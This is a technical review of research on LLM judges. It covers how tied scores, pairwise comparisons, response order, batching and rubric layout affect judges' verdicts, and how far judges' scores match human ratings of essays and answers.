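When a judge gives two responses the same score, it may have missed a difference, or there may be none. Several recent studies compare judges' scores with their verdicts on pairs, which helps distinguish these cases. They suggest that a judge usually picks the better response when one is clearly better, but chooses almost arbitrarily when the two are nearly equal. None of them shows that a required gap between scores is the right size.

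### Differences that tied scores hide

The best evidence for hidden differences comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg). GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. It scored the responses one at a time, from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 different values and gave the same score to both responses in 66.5% of pairs. In the dataset's reference scores, only 16.1% of pairs were tied.

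Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare the two responses in 7,000 pairs directly:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement, counting ties as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Recovery measures how much of the possible improvement over random choice the judge achieves. If random picks average 6, the best responses average 8 and the judge's picks average 6.5, recovery is 0.5 / 2, or 25%. Both recovery figures in the table are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs contain one normal response and one deliberately unhelpful one.

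GPT-5 gave tied scores to 3,662 pairs in which the reference preferred one response. When it compared the responses directly, it named a winner for 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy rose from 66.3% when the reference gap was small to 94.1% when it was large. A coin toss would be right half the time, so GPT-5 could detect many differences that its scores did not show.

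### A good correlation can hide poor choices

GPT-5's separate scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference across all responses, which many developers would consider acceptable. But the correlation fell to 0.27 when Landesberg compared only responses to the same prompt. The response GPT-5 scored highest was the best of the four for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

Suppose, for example, that two responses to an easy question deserve 9 and 8, and two responses to a hard question deserve 4 and 3. A judge scores the first pair 8 and 9 and the second pair 3 and 4. The overall correlation is 0.92 even though the judge scores the worse response higher both times, because it correctly gives the easy question's responses higher scores than the hard question's. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the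 variance in the reference.

Fewer ties do not necessarily make a judge better at choosing. On a sample of 500 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 tied more pairs than Gemini 2.5 Flash (59.7% against 55.2%), but its recovery was twice as high (47.7% against 23.8%). In another test on 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores for each response instead of using one. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

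Some ways of breaking ties make the order worse. Landesberg adjusted the scores of five judges with a statistical model that accounted for response length. This broke many ties and raised recovery by an average of 2.6 percentage points. But among pairs with different scores, agreement with the reference on which response was better fell by 3.7 points.

### What happened to the equal pairs?

The 78.5% figure excludes pairs with equal reference scores, because neither response would be the right choice. A forced distinction is most likely to be invented for these pairs. Landesberg doesn't report results for them separately, but the published figures allow a rough estimate.

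GPT-5's scores tied about 4,190 of the 7,000 pairs. Of these, 3,662 had a reference preference, and the other 520 or so were tied in the reference too. In direct comparison, GPT-5 called only about 270 ties in total, about 80 of them among the 3,662. At most about 190 of its ties could therefore be among the 520, so it picked a winner in at least 330 of those 520 pairs, or 63%.

Some of those winners may have been slightly better in ways the reference scores did not capture. But the prompt discouraged ties, and GPT-5 rarely declared one. Without a tie option, it would have had to pick a winner in those few cases too.

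It is also unclear whether the benefit of direct comparison extends to sets of four responses, as in the example prompt at the start. Landesberg tested this by having judges compare every response with every other. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery instead rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had a full set of comparisons.

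### When the same judge changes its verdict

The main evidence for invented differences comes from repeated judgements. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge two responses to each of 29 tasks, including writing, coding and mathematics. Yagubyan chose good responses that were meant to be hard to separate. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored each response 50 times from 1 to 10.

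On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. About half of the tasks produced roughly 90% of these differences, and verdicts on the rest hardly ever changed. On one reasoning task, 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts differed from its most common one. The rate could exceed 50% because the judge could also call a tie.

The average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can exaggerate tiny differences. A developer who ran each comparison once would often see a clear winner, with no sign that the next run might reverse the result.

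However, small score gaps don't prove that the responses were equally good. The scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so compression near the top of the scale could have hidden a real difference, as it did for many of Landesberg's pairs. The gaps were also larger than chance would produce. A single score varied by about 0.6 points from run to run, so with 50 scores per response, the averages for two responses the judge rated equally would typically differ by only about 0.1. The judges therefore seem to have had slight but real preferences, although these could reflect bias instead of quality.

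Human ratings of the same responses could have shown which it was, but the study includes none. It also covers few tasks and only two small judges from one company. GPT-4o-mini wrote one response in each pair it judged. Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses, so the changes in verdict combine ordinary randomness with position effects.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely token, reduced the share of changed verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Majority voting also made verdicts more stable, and an average of 11 runs was enough to match the verdict from all 50 runs with 95% probability. Neither method shows whether the stable verdict is correct.

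### Why close pairs are nearly coin flips

A standard model of comparisons, called the Bradley–Terry model, predicts this pattern. It gives each response a strength and makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between their strengths, Δ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

If Δ is 0, each response wins half the time. A wins 62% of the time if Δ is 0.5, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3.

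*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses this model to argue that inconsistent verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. The log-probabilities of the two outcomes differ by exactly Δ, so a reversed verdict is weak evidence of a mistake when the responses are close. Random reversals also tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

If a judge scores two nearly equal responses 8.1 and 8, randomly reversing their order has little effect, because the score difference only moves from +0.1 to −0.1. If a minimum-spread rule forces the judge to put four points between them, the same reversal moves the difference from +4 to −4.

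Brocai and Becker tested six small judges on 200 student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. Each judge compared the essays in pairs, in both orders. The table shows how often it chose the same essay both times:

| Judge | Same human grade | One grade apart | Two or more grades apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 74% | 78% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 73% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 65% | 76% | 94% |
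| Ministral 3 14B | 77% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% | 32% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 81% | 95% |

Every judge was more consistent when the human grades were further apart. But five of the six also chose the same essay both times in 62–78% of pairs with equal grades, where independent coin tosses would match half the time. The sixth, Gemma 3 4B, matched less than half the time because it always picked whichever essay came first when its two verdicts conflicted. The other five therefore had fairly stable preferences between essays that people had graded the same. They may have detected differences too small for a six-grade scale, or they may have favoured something irrelevant.

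When Brocai and Becker left out pairs of essays with equal human grades, the correlations between the judges' rankings and the human grades rose by 0.01 to 0.06. They suggest that this removed noise. But correctly distinguishing between two essays with the same human grade can't improve the correlation, so leaving out those pairs could raise it even if the judges' choices were right.

### Judges can also miss large differences

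The difference a judge can detect between two responses matters more than the true difference. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters chose which of two passages better answered a search query. Trained assessors had graded the passages, and one in each pair was clearly in a higher category. The models saw each pair in both orders and could not declare a tie.

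The judges chose the better passage in both orders in 50–61% of pairs and the worse one in both orders in 4–10%. In about 30–45% of pairs, they gave contradictory answers when the order changed. (The paper gives 24% for one judge on one dataset, but its other results imply about 30%.) Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was unacceptable, they contradicted themselves in nearly a third of pairs.

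When a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, it was right 85–93% of the time. Verdicts from a single order were right only about 72–77% of the time overall, because a judge that contradicts itself is right in one order and wrong in the other. These judges are much smaller than GPT-5, and stronger ones may miss fewer large differences.

In about 75% of the contradictory pairs, the judge put more than 95% probability on its choice in both orders, so its probabilities were little help in detecting the problem. Landesberg found similar overconfidence in GPT-5. In pairs where its token probabilities gave response A an average 98% chance of being better, A was better only 61% of the time.

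Comparing two responses can also make a judge consistently wrong. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested older judges on ordinary responses and on pairs in which one response looked impressive but didn't follow the instructions. The table shows how often three of the judges agreed with people:

| Judge | Ordinary, separate scores | Ordinary, comparison | Misleading, separate scores | Misleading, comparison |
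|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparison helped these judges with ordinary responses but hurt them with misleading ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance on the misleading pairs, so it tended to pick the wrong response.

Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations for wrong verdicts on the misleading pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaws of the response it then chose. So a judge may identify a real difference and still choose the worse response, in which case an instruction to look harder for differences would not necessarily help.

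### Few tests include equally good answers

To measure how often judges invent differences, researchers need responses that they know to be equally good. Human votes rarely establish this. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many votes it takes to detect a preference between two models. If people prefer one model with probability 0.5 + δ, the number needed for a 90% chance of detecting the preference, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

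n = 2.63 / δ²

Detecting a 60–40 preference takes about 263 votes, and detecting a 55–45 preference takes about 1,050. With fewer votes, a study may find no clear winner only because it was too small.

Close contests between models are fairly common. Lee found that six of the 34 model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena had a preference of 60–40 or weaker. But two models can split the votes evenly even when their individual responses differ clearly in quality, because each model could have the better response on half of the prompts.

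Questions with several correct answers avoid this problem. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 of them, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A judge does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

A judge that gives red, green and blue a 9 each and brown a 2 passes both tests. If a rule then requires at least two points between neighbouring scores, the nearest permitted scores are 10, 8, 6 and 2. The correct answers now span four points, the same as the gap between the lowest correct answer and the wrong one, so the judge fails the second test.

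The published results don't show how often judges invent differences. Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7 on this part and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2, but each figure combines the two tests, so a judge can lose marks either for preferring a wrong answer or for separating the correct ones too much. The judges also rated each answer separately, with no instruction to spread the scores. Malik and colleagues' questions would still be well suited to an experiment that adds such an instruction.

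*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes these questions because they don't fit its evaluation method. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also excludes them and, on the remaining questions, counts any tie for first place as wrong.

Counting ties as wrong rewards judges for forcing distinctions. Suppose a judge gives the correct response and one wrong response the same top score on 20% of questions. If it broke those ties at random, its measured accuracy would rise by ten percentage points, but its judgement would be no better. Malik and colleagues avoid this on their ordinary questions by giving half a point for a two-way tie.

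A prompt can also give the opposite instruction. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) initially instructs its RewardBench 2 judge to keep the scores of correct answers close together and save larger gaps for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. This still requires a clear distinction where there is an error, but not between equally good answers.

### The right winner is not the right gap

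As calculated earlier, forcing two tied responses four points apart helps only if their true gap is more than two points, even when the judge has the order right. If the judge sometimes gets the order wrong, the true gap must be larger still. Suppose two responses truly differ by g points. If the judge ties them, the squared error in the gap is g². If a rule forces them f points apart and the judge has the right order with probability p, the average squared error is

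p(f − g)² + (1 − p)(f + g)² = g² + f² − 2fg(2p − 1)

When p is above one half, this is smaller than g² only if

g > f / (2(2p − 1))

The table applies this formula to a required gap of four points, using Landesberg's accuracy figures:

| Probability of the right order | True gap needed for the rule to help |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 points |
| 94.1% (large reference gaps) | 2.3 points |
| 78.5% (all tied pairs with a reference preference) | 3.5 points |
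| 66.3% (small reference gaps) | 6.1 points |
| 50% | The rule never helps |

Tied responses in Landesberg's data were probably much closer than this. When several responses shared GPT-5's top score, the best of the four beat the chosen one by an average of 0.05 to 0.12 on the reference scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10. These averages include cases in which the chosen response was already the best, but they are still far below 3.5. A four-point rule would probably have made most of these gaps less accurate, even though GPT-5 could often identify the better response.

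A smaller forced gap is easier to justify. At 78.5% accuracy, a one-point gap reduces the error if the true gap is more than about 0.9 points. The no-tie scale in *CARE* similarly limits the exaggeration, because its smallest step is "slightly better".

This calculation is only a rough guide, because no published experiment appears to have tested a minimum-spread rule directly. Nor does any controlled test appear to have examined a ban on ties in numeric scoring. Landesberg's experiment comes closest to showing the benefit of a forced choice, but GPT-5 saw two responses instead of one and returned a verdict instead of a number. The comparative scoring in *AffectOmni* produced numbers, but it combined joint scoring with an instruction to tell the responses apart.

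## How far does a score depend on the other responses and their order?

A rank-then-score prompt shows the judge all the responses together, so each score can depend on which other responses are included and on the order they appear in. Some of this dependence is useful, because comparison can bring out real differences. But reordering the responses doesn't change their quality, so a score that changes with the order is partly a product of the prompt.

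### The same items in different batches

The most detailed measurements come from a related practice. To save money, people often put many unrelated items into one prompt and have a model return a verdict on each. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether the verdict on an item changes when the items around it change. They used three tasks with 2,000 items each:

- **Harm:** the model rates social media comments on a five-level scale, and insults aimed at a person or anything worse count as harmful.
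- **Grading:** the model marks short student answers as correct, partial or incorrect against a reference answer.
- **Stars:** the model estimates how many stars a customer gave in a review, and four or more count as positive.

Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in random batches of 25. Shuffling the items into new batches changed 11–22% of the decisions on harm and grading. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%, so general sensitivity to the prompt explains only part of the effect.

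For example, one student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition lies in its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct when grading it alone, partial in two batches and correct in a third. It gave each of these verdicts a probability of at least 85%.

Agreement with human labels barely changed. Compared with judging items singly, AUC, the measure used earlier for mathematical solutions, changed by between −0.033 and +0.010. The judge can be equally accurate on both sets of batches while getting different items wrong. If it gets 20 of 100 items wrong each time, but only 12 items are wrong both times, its accuracy is 80% each time and 16 decisions differ.

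Judging items in batches can also change how many reach a pass mark. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% when it judged them in batches, while its AUC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835. A developer who checked only the AUC would miss the drop in flagged comments.

Larger models were steadier: new batches changed 6–15% of the decisions made by four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. For the five main models, even with five items in a prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those made on single items.

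The effect on star ratings was much smaller, with 2.9–3.9% of decisions changing. These reviews were easy to judge, with the models reaching an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.72–0.83 on the other tasks. The models still changed their ratings of 16–21% of the reviews, but mostly to a neighbouring rating on the same side of the threshold.

Xie and Alanwar's items were independent of one another, and the prompts did not require the model to spread its verdicts. A model has more reason to compare four answers to the same question than 25 unrelated comments, and a ranking step requires it to compare them. Scores could therefore depend more on the other responses in a rank-then-score prompt, though more of that dependence could also be useful.

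### Order, slot and membership

A new batch changes three things: an item's slot in the list, the set of items that share the prompt (its membership), and the order of those other items. To separate their effects, Xie and Alanwar changed only some of them at a time. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on harm:

| What changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Order of the other items | 9.3% |
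| Order of the other items, and the item's slot | 12.3% |
| Order of the other items, and membership | 12.4% |
| All three | 13.1% |

Changing the other responses as well as the order and the slot adds only 0.8 percentage points. The 9.3% figure is less exact than the others because it covers only items in five chosen slots. Across all five models, order accounted for 62–80% of the changed decisions on harm and grading, and the choice of other responses accounted for 0–14%.

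Such shares depend on how many items lie near the threshold, so the researchers also estimated the effects on an underlying continuous score. On that score, the order of the neighbours accounted for 42–69% of the variation between batches and the slot for 9–32%. Membership accounted for 11–22% in a more precise follow-up experiment.

The continuous score also helps explain why so many decisions change. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is at the median, and the context contributes a share D of the variance. The proportion of decisions that change with a new context is then

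arccos(1 − D) / π

If the context contributes 1% of the variance in scores, 4.5% of pass/fail decisions change, rising to 14.4% if it contributes 10%. An influence that looks negligible in the scores can therefore change a noticeable share of these decisions.

One remedy is to judge each batch in several orders and take the majority verdict. This averages out the effects of order and slot, but not the effect of which items are judged together, since each batch keeps the same items. Majority votes over five orders still left 60–69% of the changed decisions, and nine orders left 52–60% while requiring nine times as many judgements.

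Mixing the items into new batches doesn't restore the single-item verdicts either. Verdicts from one random batch differed from them on 10.9–19.8% of decisions, and the majority verdict across fifteen random batches still differed on 8.4–17.8%. The batched verdicts weren't always worse, since in four of the ten combinations of model and task, the fifteen-batch majority matched the human label on more than half of the items where the two differed.

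### Do earlier verdicts matter, or only the other texts?

In joint scoring, both the other texts and the earlier scores can influence a score. Xie and Alanwar separated the two by stopping a model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item and editing what came before. Replacing the earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch, while keeping the texts, changed 7–23% of decisions on harm and grading. Replacing the neighbouring texts, while keeping the verdicts, changed 9–26%.

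Replacing both changed 9–22%, far less than the sum of the separate effects. Part of each separate effect may therefore come from the mismatch between verdicts and texts in the edited prompts.

The content of the earlier verdicts also mattered. Lowering them all by one level, except those already at the bottom, changed 8–54% of decisions. Replacing them with the verdicts the model gave when it judged each neighbour alone changed only 2–12%. These figures count changes in both directions, so they don't show whether low scores for the neighbours lower an item's score or raise it by comparison.

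These verdicts had an effect even though, unlike the earlier scores in the anchoring experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, they were on unrelated items. A written ranking could have a stronger effect because it covers the response the judge is about to score.

Reordering the other items changed 4.0% of decisions about the item in the first slot, compared with 9.9–11.8% in the other slots tested, presumably because the model writes the first verdict before any other. In a rank-then-score prompt, the order of the other items would probably affect the first score more, because the model writes that score after the ranking.

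### The case for scoring texts together

*BatchEval* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that a judge should give scores closer to human ones when it sees several texts together, because people compare texts with one another when they score them. The researchers had GPT-4 score texts in batches of ten over five rounds, with different batches each round, and averaged each text's scores.

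They tested several versions on Topical-Chat, a collection of dialogue responses with human ratings. The table shows the average Pearson correlation with those ratings over five criteria:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One text at a time, best method | 0.700 |
| Batches: analyse all texts, then score | 0.752 |
| Batches: analyse, rank, then score | 0.734 |
| Batches: analyse and score each text in turn | 0.728 |
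| Batches of similar quality: analyse all, then score | 0.671 |

The best batch method analysed all the texts before scoring any of them and mixed good and bad texts in each batch. Across four tasks, it beat the best existing judges by an average of 10.5% and cost about a third less.

Changing the batches is part of the method. For any set of scores given to the same text,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the scores

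Suppose a text deserves a 7 but gets a 6 beside strong texts and an 8 beside weak ones. The average of the two scores is still 7. Averaging a text's scores across different comparison sets can therefore cancel out the influence of the other texts. A rank-then-score prompt that runs once on one set of responses gives each text only one score, so any such error remains.

*BatchEval* also comes closest to a direct test of ranking before scoring. When GPT-4 wrote a ranking before giving scores, the correlation was slightly lower on all five criteria than when it went straight from its analysis to the scores. Yuan and colleagues had expected the ranking step to help, because people often find it easier to rank things before scoring them. They suspect that GPT-4 relied too much on the ranking and neglected the analysis and the texts. The drop from 0.752 to 0.734 is small, and newer models may behave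 differently, but the test showed no sign that writing a ranking improves the scores.

The result for batches of similar quality counts more strongly against a minimum-spread rule, because the rule changes scores most in such batches. The researchers had hoped that GPT-4 would make finer distinctions between close texts, but the correlation fell below that of scoring one text at a time. The scores of a whole batch also tended to be too high or too low compared with the same texts' averages over all rounds.

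These findings are compatible with *Judged in Company*. A correlation over many texts can improve even though many individual verdicts depend on the batch. *BatchEval* also used a stronger model and averaged over changing batches.

Researchers still recommend joint scoring. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) has judges score responses in groups of three, in both original and reversed order, and averages six scores for each response. It argues that judges repeat certain scores too often when they have nothing to compare a response with.

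Joint scoring can also make judgements too similar. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model's probabilities to find the first wrong step in each of several solutions. The method sometimes gave a very high score to the claim that every solution went wrong at the same step, regardless of where the errors were. The paper attributes this to the model learning from the earlier labels in its input.

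### When a judge sees other answers but scores only one

Other answers can affect a score even if the judge doesn't have to rate them. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had language models answer 1,500 benchmark questions, then answer again after reading statements from six invented people. The statements were all correct, all wrong or evenly split between the two. Judges rated each revised answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the statements and once with them. The answer was identical both times, so any systematic difference in scores came from the judge.

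The direction of the effect differed between judges. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher when the six people were all correct and lower when they were all wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse. Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no effect on these questions, but showed the same pattern as Mistral on the other two benchmarks.

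The reverse pattern could be a contrast effect, in which an answer looks better beside six wrong ones. In Parducci's experiments, the other items in a set similarly affected people's ratings. But Guerra and colleagues' statistical model does not account for whether the rated answer agreed with the six people, so it can't confirm this explanation.

The judges also had trouble recognising correct answers. In a separate check, the four open judges gave correct answers an average score of 3.91 and wrong answers 2.32. When the prompt included the right answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. A judge that doesn't know the answer may be easier to influence, but the researchers didn't test whether a reference answer makes judges less sensitive to what other people say.

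### Good rankings can still lead to unstable choices

Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied what happens when a model scores several candidates together and a program acts on the scores. In one task, models scored four to eight responses to the same prompt, and the scores determined which response would become the preferred example and which the rejected one in training data. The researchers repeated this with the responses in ten random orders:

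| Scorer | Quality of the top choice (maximum 1) | Pair differs between two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.655 | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training on scores | 0.684 | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for consistency | 0.701 | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, average of ten orders | 0.716 | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.726 | 48.9% |

(For the average of ten orders, the last column compares separate sets of ten.) The consistency training penalises the model when a response's score changes with the order. It made the choices more stable, but two orders still usually produced different pairs.

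The 48.9% figure for GPT-5.4 depends on how the program breaks ties, because the model gave nearly half of the candidate pairs equal scores. That figure comes from a rule that ignores the order of the responses. If the program instead keeps tied responses in their original order, the figure rises to 85.1%. If the prompt bans ties, the judge has to choose between responses it would have scored equally, and nobody can ensure that their order doesn't affect the choice.

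Reordering passages can also change which ones pass a fixed score threshold. Frohmann and colleagues had five trained versions of Qwen3-4B score passages for search queries. The versions' ranking quality differed by at most 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers reordered the passages, the sets that passed a fixed threshold overlapped by 66% for the least stable version and 84% for the most stable, measured as the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in either. The ranking measure barely changes when two similar passages swap places, but a small change in score can push a passage below the threshold.

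Replacing one passage out of 100 also changed the untrained model's top ten among the other 99 for 74.6% of queries, although average ranking quality stayed the same.

A passage's position explained little of this instability. Position and the division of passages into groups of 20 together accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the untrained model's scores for the same passage, and the rest probably came mainly from the neighbouring passages. Xie and Alanwar likewise found that an item's position mattered less than the order of its neighbours.

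### Which slot do judges favour?

According to Xu and colleagues, position effects first drew attention in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that judges comparing two responses may favour whichever comes first or whichever comes second. Since then, researchers have commonly run each comparison in both orders to cancel the effect.

The effect of response order varies widely between judge models. *Reliability without Validity* measured how often the response shown first won when judges saw every pair in both orders. That share differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. With Qwen as the judge, one of the two positions therefore won 69% of the time.

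Position effects can point in opposite directions on different questions and average out to near zero. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini had no clear overall preference for either position, but position significantly affected its verdicts on 24 of the 29 questions.

The favoured slot can also change with the task. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first response on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, but it leaned towards the second in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries. It chose the second slot both times in 273 of the 329 comparisons where swapping the summaries exposed an inconsistency, and the first slot both times in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times in 794 of 908 such comparisons and the first slot both times in one. However, *Reliability without Validity* reports a position effect of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A judge's preference measured on one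 task may therefore not hold on another.

Running both orders can also lower accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this remedy on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better than the other. Accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for every judge, because the procedure discarded correct verdicts.

### The order of score options and criteria

Position can matter even when the judge sees only one response, because the rubric lists the score options in a particular order. Xu and colleagues had six open models score texts with a five-point rubric. They presented the score options in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignored position would choose the option in each position about 20% of the time.

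On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time. Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the option in each position close to 20% of the time.

The order of the criteria also affected the scores. When one prompt covered several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, the researchers tested each criterion in every position in the list. The difference between a criterion's highest and lowest average score was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, and at most 0.80.

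All the responses in a joint-scoring prompt share one rubric, but Xu and colleagues found that a rubric's layout doesn't affect every score equally, so it can change the ranking. They compared averages over ten orders of the score options with averages over ten repeats of the usual order. The top response out of four differed on 15–41% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from ties, because repeating the same prompt usually gave the same whole-number score.

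Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect. Adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the position effect by about a third. Averaging over three orders improved agreement with people by 70% as much as averaging over ten.

### Correcting rankings for position

If a judge makes many comparisons, researchers can estimate its preference for a slot and correct for it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, add this preference to the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. In its simplest form, the probability that the judge chooses the response in the first slot is

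P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(γΔ + β)))

Here Δ is how much better the first response is, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality and β is its preference for the first slot. With β at 0.41, the judge chooses the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The full model also corrects for response length and for judges that favour models from their own family.

Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results gives two equally good responses half of the wins each, as it should. But Liu and colleagues show that it also makes the judge look less sensitive to real differences. When the responses are close in quality, the apparent sensitivity is the true sensitivity multiplied by roughly

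1 − D²

where D is the share of wins for the first slot minus the share for the second when the responses are equally good. For a judge that splits 60–40, D is 0.2 and the loss is only 4%. For one that splits 90–10, D is 0.8 and the loss is 64%.

This can distort rankings that give more weight to judges that appear more sensitive. Liu and colleagues tested their correction on 65,208 judgements from four datasets. Adding the position term reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14–23%. On MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1, so the ranking of all six models matched the one from human votes.

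The method needs many comparisons and a record of which response came first. It can't correct the scores from a single rank-then-score prompt, where each response appears in only one position.

### How a slight preference becomes a four-point gap

Suppose response A deserves an 8.0 and response B an 8.1. The judge assesses both correctly, except that it adds 0.2 points to whichever comes first. The table shows its scores without a spread rule and the nearest scores that satisfy a four-point rule on a scale from 1 to 10:

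| Order in the prompt | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A = 8.2, B = 8.1 | A = 10, B = 6 |
| B, A | A = 8.0, B = 8.3 | A = 6, B = 10 |

Swapping the responses changes A's score by 0.2 points without the rule and by four points with it. If a developer always puts the same system's response first, that system can win by four points every time even if its responses are slightly worse.

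Running the prompt in both orders and averaging the scores would give each response an 8, which is close to the truth. But this works only because the preference for the first slot is larger than the real difference between the responses. If B deserved an 8.5 instead, it would rank first in either order. Both runs would then give B a 10 and A a 6, so their averages would be four points apart when the true gap is half a point.

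## How closely do judges' scores match human scores?

Some judges give scores that are closer together than people's. Others score nearly everything too low or too high, and on some material judges spread their scores more widely than people do. A minimum-spread rule would be easiest to defend if all judges had the first fault.

Judges' scores can match human scores very closely. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a judge and human raters scored 100 answers to questions that require combining several facts. For factual accuracy, the judge averaged 3.21 and the human raters 3.17, with a Pearson correlation of 0.88. For fluency, the averages were 4.34 and 4.39, with a correlation of 0.86. The judge gave about the same average scores as the human raters and ranked the answers in a similar order, so forcing it to spread its scores would have corrected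 little.

The match can also be poor. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari had two small judges score 300 responses by GPT-2, a very weak model, from 0 to 100. On average, Llama 3 8B scored the responses 23.0 points higher than nine human raters did, and Qwen2.5 7B 9.5 points higher. The judges' correlations with the human scores were only 0.28 and 0.34. The human raters agreed almost perfectly with one another, so noise in their ratings can't explain the mismatch. Repeating the prompt wouldn't have revealed it, because the judges gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% and 92.3% of the responses.

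### Most judges mark essays too harshly

Severity is examiners' term for a rater's general tendency to give low scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the August 2026 essay study mentioned earlier for its halo figures, Sunkavalli measured the severity of 12 judges. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the scores.

The judges marked two collections of essays three times each. The first contains 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The second contains 1,400 English essays from four sets in ASAP, a public collection from a 2012 essay-scoring competition. Two trained raters independently marked each English essay. Each Portuguese essay has only one score, from the website where the student submitted it, so the Portuguese scores are a weaker reference.

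The table shows how far each judge's average was from the human average, with minus signs for judges that were too harsh:

| Judge | Portuguese essays (points out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores (Portuguese) | English essays (share of score range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4% |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7% |
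| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2% |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | not tested |

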